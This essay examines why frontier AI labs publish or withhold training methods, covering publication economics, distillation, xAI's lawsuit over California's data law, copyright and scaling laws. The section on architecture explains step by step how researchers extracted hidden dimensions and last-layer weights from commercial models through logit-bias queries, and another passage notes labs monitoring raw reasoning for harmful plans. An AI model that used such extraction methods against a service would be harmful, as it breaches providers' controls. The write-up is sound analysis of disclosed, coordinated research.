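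Publication costs the company 6 in expected profit, but the scientist accepts 8 less in pay, so both are better off by 2. If publication instead raised the probability of entry to 30%, the expected loss would be 12, which is more than publishing is worth to the scientist, so the two sides would agree on secrecy.

The company in this example gains nothing directly from other people reading its research. It publishes because a person it wants to employ values publishing, and wage studies suggest that scientists accept lower pay in exchange for being able to publish. The example also shows that $p$ should count only the extra chance of helping a rival. A 10% risk of entry exists even under secrecy, so publishing adds only the other 10 percentage points.

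Publishing the details of a discovery does a company little harm if a patent stops rivals from using it, and Gans and colleagues conclude that stronger patents are likely to make companies more open. Their example is Human Genome Sciences, a biotechnology company that published 52 research articles in 1999. After political leaders cast doubt on gene patents in 2000 and the US patent office tightened its requirements in 2001, the company published fewer than 40 a year. This is rather weak evidence because it concerns only one company, and that company's patent filings rose over the same period.

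AI labs probably get less of this protection for their training methods. A rival's data mixture or order of training stages is hard to see in the finished model, so a lab would struggle to prove that anyone had copied its own. If so, a lab must mostly choose between keeping a training recipe secret and publishing it without protection, which favours secrecy.

Some other assumptions fit frontier labs only partly. Gans and colleagues assume that one scientist and one company agree on publication before the research starts. Frontier labs work in large teams, which may divide the credit among dozens of people. The labs can also change the rules later, as some did after recruiting academics with promises of publication. And because a frontier lab already has strong competitors, it usually risks losing part of a lead by publishing, rather than a monopoly.

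Gans and colleagues deliberately left out any direct benefit to the company from publishing, but there is evidence for several. *Why do firms publish?* (Rotolo, Camerani and colleagues, 2022) reviews 164 studies of publishing by companies and groups the incentives into five kinds. Besides attracting researchers and building a reputation, companies publish to get access to outside knowledge, support their patent strategies and help sell products. So $B$ should cover more than recruiting, reputation and safety. A company may even publish an idea because it fears competition, to stop a competitor from patenting it.

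In a second version of the model by Gans and colleagues, which covers several generations of researchers, scientists also value citations. They get cited only if later researchers publish too, so there can be an equilibrium in which nobody publishes because nobody expects anyone else to. If something similar happens among AI labs, a few companies publishing less could reduce the rewards of publishing for the rest. Publication would then fall even if no lab's secrets had become more valuable.

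### Other explanations and how to detect them

A lab may withhold something because it is dangerous. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) gives the example of some research on attacks against AI systems, which could teach attackers to defeat safeguards. The best sign of this motive is whom the lab tells in private. A lab worried about misuse has reason to warn trusted competitors and government testers, while a lab protecting its lead would keep the finding from competitors above all. A lab worried about misuse would also withhold dangerous material that has no commercial value.

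Secrecy driven by legal worries should be concentrated in subjects that lead to lawsuits, such as copyrighted training data or harm to users, and it should change after legal events. If a lab described its data fully soon after winning a copyright case, fear of liability would look like the main reason for its earlier silence. If it still refused, competition would become a more likely explanation.

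In the basic model of Gans and colleagues, researchers' bargaining power affects their pay but not whether they publish, because the wage can adjust until both sides are content. In a real company, the wage might not adjust enough, and a famous researcher who threatens to leave may get a paper approved that a junior colleague could not. Publication would then depend on who made a discovery as well as what it was, so a lab could publish one finding and withhold a similar one. Approvals might also become rarer when researchers had fewer other employers to choose from.

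Writing a paper also takes time. Suppose a finding has $B = 3$ and $L = 1$, but the effort of writing it up counts for 4. The lab won't publish, although it has almost nothing to hide. If this is common, the unpublished findings should mostly be minor, and more of them should appear when a lab accepts short blog posts or gives researchers time to write. Effort can't explain every omission, though. OpenAI had already fitted the curve that forecast GPT-4's loss, and printing the curve's three fitted values would have taken almost no work.

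Habit can keep a lab open or closed after the original reasons have gone. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) asked researchers whether labs would release highly capable models to the public. Six interviews touched on business models and company culture, including the view that some AI leaders deeply value openness. These remarks were about models, not papers, but Rotolo and colleagues cite evidence that companies with academic founders are more likely to publish. If habit matters a lot, a lab's behaviour should change little as its competitive position changes, but change suddenly when new leaders arrive.

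Finally, the lab may be wrong about $p$ and $g$. Its choices depend on its managers' estimates of them, and the managers may know little about what rivals have already found. Google's decision to publish the Transformer, for example, is consistent with Google having badly underestimated how much the paper would help competitors such as OpenAI, but also with it having expected this and still thought publication worthwhile. One sign of a mistake would be a reversal, such as a lab tightening its rules soon after a rival made good use of one of its papers. Another would be two labs in similar positions treating the same finding differently.

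### Private loss and social loss

Even if a lab judges its own losses perfectly, its choices don't reveal how much its secrecy harms everyone else. In the table above, the company earns 60 less if a rival enters. But the rival earns 40 if its profit matches the company's, and customers typically gain too because competition lowers prices. Most of the company's loss is therefore a transfer to other people. Smith makes the same point about Verrecchia's cost, which is pure waste to the company but may come with a benefit to others if it arises because they can use the information.

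Later research adds to the difference. In the second model by Gans and colleagues, a team that can build on a published result avoids the cost of redoing the underlying research, which every new team has to pay again under secrecy. The original company ignores this saving when it decides whether to publish, unless it can charge for it through a patent licence.

Publishing can also harm society more than it harms the lab. If a paper makes it easier to build a weapon, the victims bear most of the harm, and $L$ includes only what the lab loses through lawsuits, regulation or a damaged reputation.

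Publication choices can't reveal the size of this gap, so measuring it requires looking at what outsiders do with a finding. Habibi found that open-sourcing an advanced language model led to more research-related activity, a benefit that the company releasing the model may hardly notice. A lab may also hardly notice the benefit to alignment researchers at universities. If $L = 4$ and $B = 3$ for a detail of its training, the lab would withhold it whether it could save those researchers 30 units of work or none.

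## How much do labs think their training secrets are worth?

A lab gives up very little by staying silent, so its silence doesn't show whether a secret is worth a fortune or hardly anything. Better evidence comes from insiders who have said what they think the secrets are worth, and from labs that have made their products less useful, or gone to court, to keep particular facts private.

### A hundred million dollars in a few lines of code

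The best-known figure comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. At a Council on Foreign Relations event in March 2025, he said there are "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code" (transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*).

Amodei gave the number while listing what he wanted from the US government, including help against industrial espionage, particularly from China. He was sure that people were trying to steal such secrets and thought they might be succeeding. So he had a reason to choose an impressive number, and he didn't explain what it measured. It could be what a lab spent to find the method, what the method saves, or what the lab would lose if a rival had it, and only the last is competitive loss.

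As a saving, $100 million is quite plausible. Amodei said the cost of training a model was heading from $100 million towards $10 billion. On a $1 billion training run, a change that cuts the compute by 10% saves $100 million. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Kahn (2026), in *The big takeaways and big questions from Anthropic's S-1*, so $100 million is less than 2% of its bill for six months. (Some of that money presumably paid for serving customers, which a better training method might not make cheaper.)

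A saving of this size doesn't put a lab far ahead, however. Amodei said that the cost of producing a given level of capability was falling about fourfold a year because of better algorithms. If a secret reduces the cost to a fraction $f$ of what it was, ordinary progress catches up after

$$t = \frac{\ln(1/f)}{\ln 4} \text{ years}$$

For a 10% saving, $f = 0.9$ and $t$ is about 0.076 years, or four weeks. A secret that halved the cost would be worth six months.

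This seems to imply that secrets lose their value quickly. But Amodei also said that spending on models was growing about tenfold a year, and the same percentage saving is worth more on a bigger run. Suppose being the only lab with a method is worth $V_0$ today, and the chance that no rival has found it halves every $H$ months. After $t$ months its expected value is

$$V(t) = V_0 \times 10^{t/12} \times 2^{-t/H}$$

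If $H$ is 2 months, a $100 million secret is worth about $16 million after a year. If $H$ is 6 months, it is worth $250 million. Its value doesn't change if $H$ is about 3.6 months. This calculation overstates how well secrets hold their value, because spending can't grow tenfold a year for long and some methods stop helping at larger scales. Still, a lab that expects its rivals to take six months to find something has a reason to keep it secret, even if the field is moving fast.

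Some insiders have thought the secrets were worth much less. In 2023 the newsletter SemiAnalysis published a leaked memo by Luke Sernau, a Google engineer, under the title *We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI*. Sernau wrote that Google had "no secret sauce". He argued that labs could hardly keep the technology secret when researchers regularly took their knowledge to other companies, and that volunteers working on open models were catching up quickly. He was writing for colleagues, so he had less reason than Amodei to impress outsiders. But he was one engineer arguing for a change of strategy, and Google DeepMind's stricter publication rules suggest that his superiors disagreed.

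### What a rival could work out about the architecture

A secret is worth less if rivals can find it out for themselves. Researchers have tried to uncover the architecture of models from outside. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered a few facts about commercial models using only ordinary queries.

Before a model produces a token, it has computed a list of $h$ numbers called the hidden state. Its last layer turns these into $l$ scores, called logits, one for each token in its vocabulary:

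$$z = W g(p)$$

Here $p$ is the prompt, $g(p)$ is the hidden state, and $W$ is a table of weights with $l$ rows and $h$ columns. The vocabulary size $l$ is much larger than the hidden state's size $h$. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, while $h$ is typically a few thousand.

Every score is therefore a fixed mixture of the same $h$ numbers. If $h$ is 2,048, an attacker who has collected 2,048 sufficiently varied lists of scores can write every further list as a combination of those. To find $h$, the attacker sends the model many random prompts and counts how many of the resulting lists are independent. Rounding errors make this count slightly inexact, so Carlini and colleagues used singular values, which measure how much the data varies in each independent direction, and looked for the point where they suddenly drop.

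The method estimated the number of dimensions to within 1 for five of the six open models it was tested on. For GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768 because the model was using only 757 of its dimensions.

Commercial services didn't show the full list of scores. OpenAI's showed the log probabilities of only the five likeliest tokens, but it also let users add a bias to the score of any token they chose. An attacker could add a large bias $b$ to token $i$, which pushed it into the top five, and compare its log probability $y_i$ with that of an unbiased token $r$:

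$$z_i - z_r = y_i - y_r - b$$

Repeating this for other tokens recovers as many scores as the attacker needs.

Carlini and colleagues extracted the whole last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20, and confirmed that their hidden dimensions were 1,024 and 2,048. They found the hidden dimension of gpt-3.5-turbo for under $200 and estimated that extracting its last layer would cost under $2,000.

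The researchers had told the affected companies about the attack and obtained OpenAI's approval before extracting its models' weights, and they deleted the data afterwards. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make the attack harder or more expensive. OpenAI also asked them not to publish the hidden dimension of gpt-3.5-turbo, and the researchers left it out.

The request is revealing because that number is such a small part of the design. For a standard Transformer with $n$ layers, the number of parameters is roughly

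$$N \approx 12\,n\,h^2$$

For Meta's LLaMA 7B, which has 32 layers and $h = 4{,}096$, the formula gives 6.4 billion parameters. For LLaMA 65B, which has 80 layers and $h = 8{,}192$, it gives 64 billion. But someone who knows only $h$ still has to guess the number of layers, and the formula fails for models that use only some of their parameters on each token. The layer that the attack recovers is also small. In LLaMA 7B it has about 131 million weights, or 2% of the model.

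OpenAI may have cared about the number because a model's size affects what it costs to run. A rival or large customer who knew the size could estimate OpenAI's profit on each query and bargain accordingly. Or OpenAI may have had a rule against confirming anything about its models. The changes to the services are somewhat better evidence that the companies wanted to protect the models, because those changes restricted features that paying customers used. But the companies probably also wanted to prevent more serious attacks that built on this one.

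Attacks of this kind have progressed slowly. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) looks one layer deeper. It relies on the fact that a set of points can span more dimensions than there are directions to move within it. A coiled wire spans three dimensions, but an ant on it can only go forwards or backwards. If the hidden states behave like the wire, the model probably has a narrow layer just before the last one, which counting independent lists would miss. The method gives a rough outline of one more layer out of the dozens in a large model.

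For a well-funded competitor, the architecture is probably the least valuable of the three secrets. A rival that doesn't know how GPT-6 Astra is built can start from the design of an open-weight model. The basic ideas, such as the Transformer, last a long time, but labs have to choose the exact dimensions again for each new model.

### Why data mixtures and recipes are harder to find

A lab can't determine a rival's data mixture by examining the finished model. If a model reproduces a page of a novel, it almost certainly trained on that page, but this reveals little about whether novels made up 1% or 10% of the data. The most reliable way to find a good proportion is to train models on several mixtures and compare them, so a lab that learned a rival's mixture could skip many of those experiments.

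Some of this knowledge goes out of date faster than the rest. The best proportions may change with the size of the model or the product a lab wants to build. A good source of data can stay useful for years, especially if nobody else has noticed it or the lab has an exclusive licence.

The training recipe seems to be the most valuable of the three, because most of the cost of developing a model goes into finding out what works. For example, Amodei said that DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, had spent a few million dollars on training its model but billions on the research and other work around it, as Anthropic had. A rival with the recipe would still have to pay for the training run but could avoid much of the research.

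Training methods do spread, however. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, the first widely known reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI didn't publish how it trained the model. In March 2025, Amodei said that OpenAI had made the innovation first and that others, including Anthropic, had since made their own versions. By then DeepSeek had also released a reasoning model and a paper on how it was trained. The main idea had therefore stayed exclusive for about four months, close to the point where growth in spending and loss of exclusivity cancel out.

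OpenAI's announcement itself helped its rivals by showing them that the approach worked. The details may have stayed secret for much longer. Amodei predicted that labs would extend this kind of reasoning from mathematics and programming to many other tasks, adding that he was speaking "without being too specific".

### Distillation and hidden reasoning

A rival can also get some of the benefit of a training recipe without learning it. In distillation, the rival sends a strong model many questions and trains a weaker one to reproduce the answers. The answers demonstrate the strong model's abilities, so the rival doesn't need to know how that model acquired them.

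The more a service reveals about a stronger model's output, the more a student model can learn from it. A single token shows which word the stronger model chose. A list of probabilities also shows which other words were nearly as likely. Reasoning text adds the steps that led to the answer, which are especially useful on hard problems, where it is difficult to work out the method from the answer alone.

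In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford-led team trained an open model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 selected questions, using reasoning text and answers from one of Google's Gemini models. The open model's score on a hard school mathematics competition rose from about 27% to 50%. It already knew a lot of mathematics, so the examples probably taught it how to use what it knew. A rival with a good base model may therefore need very little of a lab's reasoning text.

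OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning from the start and showed users a summary written by a model instead. *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, which announced o1, gave three reasons: user experience, competitive advantage, and keeping the option to monitor the reasoning. The third is a safety argument. A lab that wants to catch a model planning something harmful would rather not train it to make its reasoning presentable, and unpolished reasoning may contain things the lab doesn't want customers to see. Google and Anthropic, which had been showing more of the raw text, also moved to summaries in 2025.

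Hiding a model's reasoning is better evidence that labs value their training secrets than withholding a parameter count, because it makes the product worse. OpenAI admitted that hiding the reasoning had disadvantages, and some developers complained when Google stopped showing the raw text, which they had used to debug their software. The labs hid it anyway, though the safety argument and the wish for a tidy product may be part of the reason.

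According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic told investors in its October 2026 S-1 that third parties have tried to copy, distil, extract or reverse-engineer its models, including through systematic queries. The filing warns that such copying could make its products less distinctive, let competitors launch cheaper ones, and reproduce its models' abilities without its safety controls. It also describes model weights as a valuable target for state-sponsored thieves.

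A company selling shares has good legal reasons to list every risk it can think of, so a warning is weak evidence of how large the company thinks the risk is. But Zhou reports that Anthropic also says the attempts have already happened, and a false statement of fact in such a document could expose Anthropic to lawsuits.

The US government has taken the same view of distillation. In September 2026 three security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) reports the dispute that followed. Chinese officials had already defended distillation in July as a standard technique. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and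 Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Both sides benefit if people believe their version. If the official is right, labs protect their lead more by restricting what their models show than by withholding papers. But distillation mostly teaches a student model to do what the stronger model already does. A company that wants to overtake the stronger model needs a better training recipe, so training recipes keep some value even where distillation is easy.

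### What xAI went to court to protect

Since January 1, 2026, California's Assembly Bill 2013 has required developers to publish a high-level summary of the data used to develop generative AI systems available to Californians, including systems released since 2022. The summary must cover 12 topics, such as the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information, and when the developer collected it.

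xAI sued three days before the law took effect. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its claim that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". In a later motion, which Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026) describes, the company said that developers spend significant time and money finding high-quality data and that the law would "gut the AI industry".

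xAI argued that California's AI training data law was unconstitutional because it took the company's trade secrets without compensation, forced it to speak, and was too vague to follow. In March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to suspend the law while the case continued. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) sets out his reasoning. Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets in principle, but found that xAI had relied mostly on hypotheticals. It hadn't alleged that it used unique datasets, that they were much larger or smaller than its competitors', or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. It had also acknowledged that many AI companies' datasets would overlap.

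xAI's argument about forced speech did best. Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that the company would eventually win on it, but that wasn't enough to suspend the law.

xAI's vagueness about its data has two possible explanations. Perhaps it had no particularly valuable secret. Or perhaps it had one and didn't want to describe it in a public complaint. The second explanation is less convincing than it first seems, because American courts often let companies file trade secrets under seal, and because xAI could have said that its cleaning methods were unusual without saying what they were.

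xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18. The court had published no decision by November 28, so California's law remained in force (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). In its reply brief, xAI argued that even a partial account of its sources could reveal to rivals what data to collect. California's lawyers answered that the law asks only for high-level descriptions and that xAI still hadn't identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. Danielle Forrest, one of the appeal judges, asked the state's lawyers where its power to demand information would end.

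xAI's argument is plausible for an unusual source that rivals have overlooked. It is much weaker for the kind of summary that companies have actually published. OpenAI's groups the data for all its systems into broad sources, such as public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. The most specific thing in it may be that OpenAI began collecting data around 2018. xAI published a similar summary the day after it sued, and described it as revealing no trade secrets.

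Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, were working to comply, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026). CAIDP is an advocacy group that supports the law. The Knight Institute at Columbia University also supports it, and argues in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that users need such information to make informed decisions. If every lab had thought a summary would give away valuable secrets, more of them would probably have sued. The others most likely expected to satisfy the law with broad categories. The lawsuit is weak evidence that xAI's data is worth a great deal, because xAI may have sued partly on principle and the legal fees are trivial for a company of its size.

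xAI has also tried to stop secrets from leaving with its staff. It sued a former engineer over trade secrets in August 2025, as PPC Land notes, and later sued OpenAI. A judge has since dismissed the OpenAI case without letting xAI amend its complaint a second time. According to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*, the revised complaint did not plausibly allege that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from former xAI employees.

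The court ruled on what OpenAI knew and did, not on whether the information was valuable. The ruling does show how hard it can be to hold a competitor responsible when an employee moves. An engineer can memorise a few lines of code, and a new employer may benefit without asking for them. A lab that expects this has a reason to publish less and to tell fewer of its own researchers about its best methods.

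### Copyright as a reason for silence

Training data is among the subjects companies disclose least about. In 2023 Sutskever attributed this to competition, but a company that lists its data may also give evidence to people who want to sue it.

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books, as The Rio Times reported in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (November 2026). This is 15 times the value Amodei put on a few lines of code. The claims concerned pirated copies in particular, so most data carries less legal risk, but a lab that had used pirated books would have had a strong reason to keep quiet about them even if no rival cared.

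Winning in court has not obviously made labs more open. In June 2025, two California judges ruled that AI companies' training on books was fair use, which US law permits without the owner's consent. Meta won one of the cases, but its Transparency Index score fell sharply that year.

But these victories didn't remove the legal risk. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that the judge in the Meta case said such copying would often be illegal, and that 13 authors asked him for permission to appeal, citing conflicting decisions on the question. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that a judge in a separate case over song lyrics called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery". A lab that feared lawsuits in 2023 still had reason to fear them in 2026, so copyright may still be a reason for its continued silence.

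Copyright doesn't explain why labs withhold the number of layers, the optimiser settings or the order of training stages, since none of these reveals whose work a lab used. It also explains their silence about the proportions of different kinds of data less well than their silence about sources. A lab could say that 30% of its data was computer code without naming any programs. It might worry that a figure for books would help authors calculate damages, but it could withhold only that figure. Since labs usually withhold all the proportions, competition probably accounts for a good part of their silence about data too.

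Confidential disclosure can help show whether a lab is hiding its training data from rivals or from people who might sue. A lab that worries only about rivals should be fairly willing to show its data to a court that keeps the list sealed. A lab that worries about liability should resist even that, because the people suing it would see the list. In one copyright case, Meta identified only nine magazine issues, from a 17-year period, that it had used in training. The judge said the idea that there were only nine "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. Meta may have had trouble searching an enormous dataset, or nine may be the true number. If it did leave issues out, fear of competitors would not explain why very well.

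## Why do labs still publish scaling studies and efficiency methods?

Frontier labs still publish some capabilities research that their competitors can use. In 2022, for example, DeepMind explained how to train a better language model with the same compute. It would have withheld this finding if its only aim had been to keep useful results from rivals.

### What a rival can learn from a scaling law

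A scaling law is an equation that predicts a model's performance from the resources that go into training it. Researchers fit it to the results of small models, as OpenAI did to forecast GPT-4's loss. The best-known version predicts a model's loss $L$ from its number of parameters $N$ and the number of tokens $D$ in its training data:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

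$E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The term with $N$ is the penalty for limited model size, and the term with $D$ is the penalty for limited data. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ determine how quickly these penalties shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow.

OpenAI published the first influential language model scaling laws in January 2020. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish, Amodei and colleagues concluded that a lab with ten times as much compute should make its model about 5.5 times as large but use only about 1.8 times as much data. Labs then trained very large models on fairly little data. DeepMind, for instance, trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens.

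DeepMind then discovered that this was a mistake. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models and concluded that size and data should grow at about the same rate. They fitted $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. To check their conclusion, they trained Chinchilla, a smaller model than Gopher, on much more data. The formula gives these results for the two models:

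| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Penalty for limited size | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Penalty for limited data | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla took roughly the same compute to train as Gopher, but it was a smaller model trained on more data. It did better on most tests and cost much less to run. Competitors could use this finding straight away. Meta drew on it for LLaMA 65B, which it trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and released in 2023.

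DeepMind also published Chinchilla's architecture and the proportions of its data mixture, though not the data or the weights. Even so, a rival couldn't reuse the five fitted numbers. Code is easier to predict than conversation, for example, so a mixture with more code should have a lower $E$, and a different architecture may change $A$ and $\alpha$. The rival would have to train its own small models and fit the equation again. The general advice to increase model size and data together is much easier to transfer.

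OpenAI published the fitted constants for its scaling laws in 2020, but its 2023 GPT-4 report gave a forecast without them. By then every serious competitor knew that scaling laws worked. The forecast could impress customers and policymakers while giving rivals little they could use.

### Meta's scaling law for reinforcement learning

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tried to make reinforcement learning equally predictable. Most of them did the work at Meta. They trained models on mathematics problems and measured the share of attempts that succeeded. Since this share can't exceed 1, they fitted an S-shaped curve, here with two symbols renamed:

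$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{R_{\max} - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^k}$$

$R_0$ is the starting success rate, $R_{\max}$ is the ceiling the model approaches with unlimited compute, and $k$ is the steepness of the curve. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain. If $k$ is 2, the model makes 80% of that gain at twice $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 94% at four times $C_{\text{mid}}$.

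The curve helps a lab judge a training method before paying for a full run. Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 processor-hours of training for a model with 8 billion parameters, then trained for another 50,000 and found that the results closely followed the forecast. They also found that some methods that looked best in short runs fell behind in long ones. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Several other popular techniques mostly changed how fast a model approached its ceiling.

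The study took over 400,000 processor-hours, or about $1.6 million at an assumed $4 an hour. The team described its recipe, ScaleRL, in detail and used a public set of about 53,000 problems, but the code it released was for fitting curves, not training models. The largest model it tested was Llama 4 Scout, which Meta had already released.

It isn't clear how long Meta had these results before publishing them, but many of the ingredients were already public. Khatri and colleagues built ScaleRL from existing methods, taking its loss function and the precision fix from work by MiniMax, a Chinese company. OpenAI had also increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and its successor o3, so it presumably had its own way of planning such runs.

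Meta launched a new model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. According to Fortune (2026), the company said that its reinforcement learning now produced "smooth, predictable gains" and that it could match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. ScaleRL was meant to produce predictable gains. But *Life After Llama* lists Muse Spark's size, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed, so outsiders can't tell whether Meta used ScaleRL, improved it or replaced it.

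Other people have used the ScaleRL paper. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) takes one of its example training settings from it. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) confirms that the S-shaped curve fits well, but finds that the curve usually levels off far beyond the compute most researchers have access to. Within their range, a simpler formula, in which performance rises with the logarithm of compute, fits about as well.

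### TurboQuant

As a language model writes, it stores numbers for every earlier token to avoid recomputing them. This store, the key-value cache, grows with the length of the text and can fill a processor's memory. *TurboQuant* (Zandieh, Daliri and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to compress it.

Their method first applies a random rotation to each list of numbers, so that each number follows almost the same bell-shaped distribution whatever the original data looked like. The researchers know this distribution in advance, so they can work out the best rounding levels once and reuse them for all the data. Rounding biases the model's comparisons between tokens, so a version of the method uses one of its bits per number to remove that bias.

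With $b$ bits per number, the average squared error for a list of length 1 is at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{3}\,\pi}{2} \times 4^{-b} \approx 2.7 \times 4^{-b}$$

Each extra bit cuts the limit on TurboQuant's error to a quarter. Zandieh and colleagues also proved that no method can guarantee an error below $4^{-b}$ on every input, so another method can't beat TurboQuant's guarantee by more than a factor of about 2.7.

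Google researchers and their collaborators posted the TurboQuant paper in April 2025, but it got much more attention eleven months later. Zandieh and Mirrokni (2026), in *TurboQuant*, a post on Google's research site, announced that the method shrank the cache at least sixfold and, at 3 bits, didn't reduce accuracy. *A Note on TurboQuant and the Earlier DRIVE/EDEN Line of Work* (2026) cites Korean news reports that memory-chip makers' shares then fell. Investors were reacting to a method that competitors could have read about eleven months earlier.

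Zandieh and Mirrokni tested TurboQuant on open models. They named Gemini as the kind of model that could benefit, but didn't claim that Google used the method in it. They also reported that TurboQuant made one step of the computation up to eight times faster on Nvidia chips than it was with 32-bit numbers, but companies usually serve models with 16 bits or fewer.

Outside tests were less favorable. In *A First Comprehensive Study of TurboQuant*, Kurtić, Goin and Marques of the software company Red Hat tried four versions on models with 30 billion to more than 200 billion parameters. The 3-bit version lost up to about 20 points on hard reasoning tests. A 4-bit version fitted up to 3.4 times as much text into the cache and usually lost 1 to 4 points. But all four versions slowed the software, which produced text at 66% to 80% of its speed without compression. The researchers recommended an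 existing 8-bit format instead for most users.

The processor maker AMD found a case where TurboQuant did better. When 32 users each had a separate long context, the 8-bit cache kept running out of space, so the system had to recompute text it had discarded. TurboQuant avoided most of this and produced 1.63 times as much text. Mellor (2026), in *Qdrant and TurboQuant compression*, reports that the database company Qdrant has also built a compression scheme on TurboQuant.

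### Two kinds of architecture paper

OpenAI released the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. In 2024 it had asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish the hidden dimension of gpt-3.5-turbo, but OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the hidden dimension of both new models, which is 2,880. The card also reports that gpt-oss-120b has 36 layers and 116.8 billion parameters, but uses only 5.1 billion of them on each token. Each layer routes the token to 4 of 128 small networks, called experts.

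Anyone who downloaded the weights could have found most of this, so OpenAI gave away little more by writing it down. It did disclose one number that the weights don't contain, the 2.1 million hours of Nvidia H100 time used to train the larger model.

OpenAI was much vaguer about the data, which it described as "trillions of tokens" with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. The training time gives only a rough estimate of the amount. An H100 can do about $10^{15}$ operations a second, and training takes about six operations per active parameter per token. If the chips ran at between 10% and 40% of their maximum speed, the model was trained on between 24 and 97 trillion tokens, or fewer if many of the hours went to reinforcement learning. OpenAI said the reinforcement learning used techniques similar to those for o3, but it hadn't published those techniques.

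Google's architecture papers propose new designs instead of describing finished products. *Titans* (2025) gives the Transformer a memory made of a small neural network that updates its own parameters as it reads. The design can handle more than 2 million tokens of context. *Nested Learning* (2025) treats a network as a set of nested optimisation problems and uses this view to suggest new architectures and training algorithms. It is unclear whether Gemini uses either idea, so the papers don't show whether Google publishes the methods it uses in its products.

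Google has also released software that is useful in production. InfoQ's *Google Open-Sources TPU Sync for KV Cache and Weight Transfer on TPUs* (2026) describes a library for moving model weights and key-value caches around TPUs, Google's own processors.

### Testing five explanations

A lab might publish a useful finding because rivals already know it, because the lab doesn't use it itself, or because only companies with a lot of compute can exploit it. Wide adoption might also help the lab sell hardware or cloud services, or set a standard. Or its researchers might have pressed for permission to publish. The table shows how well each explanation fits.

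| | ScaleRL | TurboQuant | Titans and Nested Learning | gpt-oss | TPU Sync |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals already knew it | Partly | Partly | Poorly | Well | Unclear |
| The lab doesn't use it | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Partly | Unclear |
| Only large companies can exploit it | Poorly | Poorly | Unclear | Poorly | Poorly |
| Adoption helps the lab's business | Poorly | Weakly | Poorly | Partly | Very well |
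| Authors wanted to publish | Well | Well | Plausibly | Poorly | Poorly |

Among these releases, gpt-oss best supports the idea that labs publish what rivals already know. Its model card cites earlier papers for nearly every part of the architecture, including the methods for representing word order and handling long texts. OpenAI also launched GPT-5, a much stronger model, two days after releasing gpt-oss, so anything a competitor learned from gpt-oss was about a model OpenAI had already surpassed.

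TurboQuant was a newer result, but rivals could have got much of the same benefit from other methods. The Weekly Kaitchup's *TurboQuant* (2026) estimates that researchers had already published well over 100 methods that could beat the simple ones in common serving software. TurboQuant's random rotation wasn't new, since RaBitQ, a 2024 method for searching databases of vectors, also uses one.

This explanation fits Titans poorly because the design was new. But the design was also unproven in very large models, and a rival would have had to spend a lot of money to find out whether it worked there. In the model of publication described earlier, the chance $p$ that a rival could profit from the paper may have been small even though no rival had the idea. A lab loses fairly little by publishing a promising idea if it withholds the results of testing it at scale.

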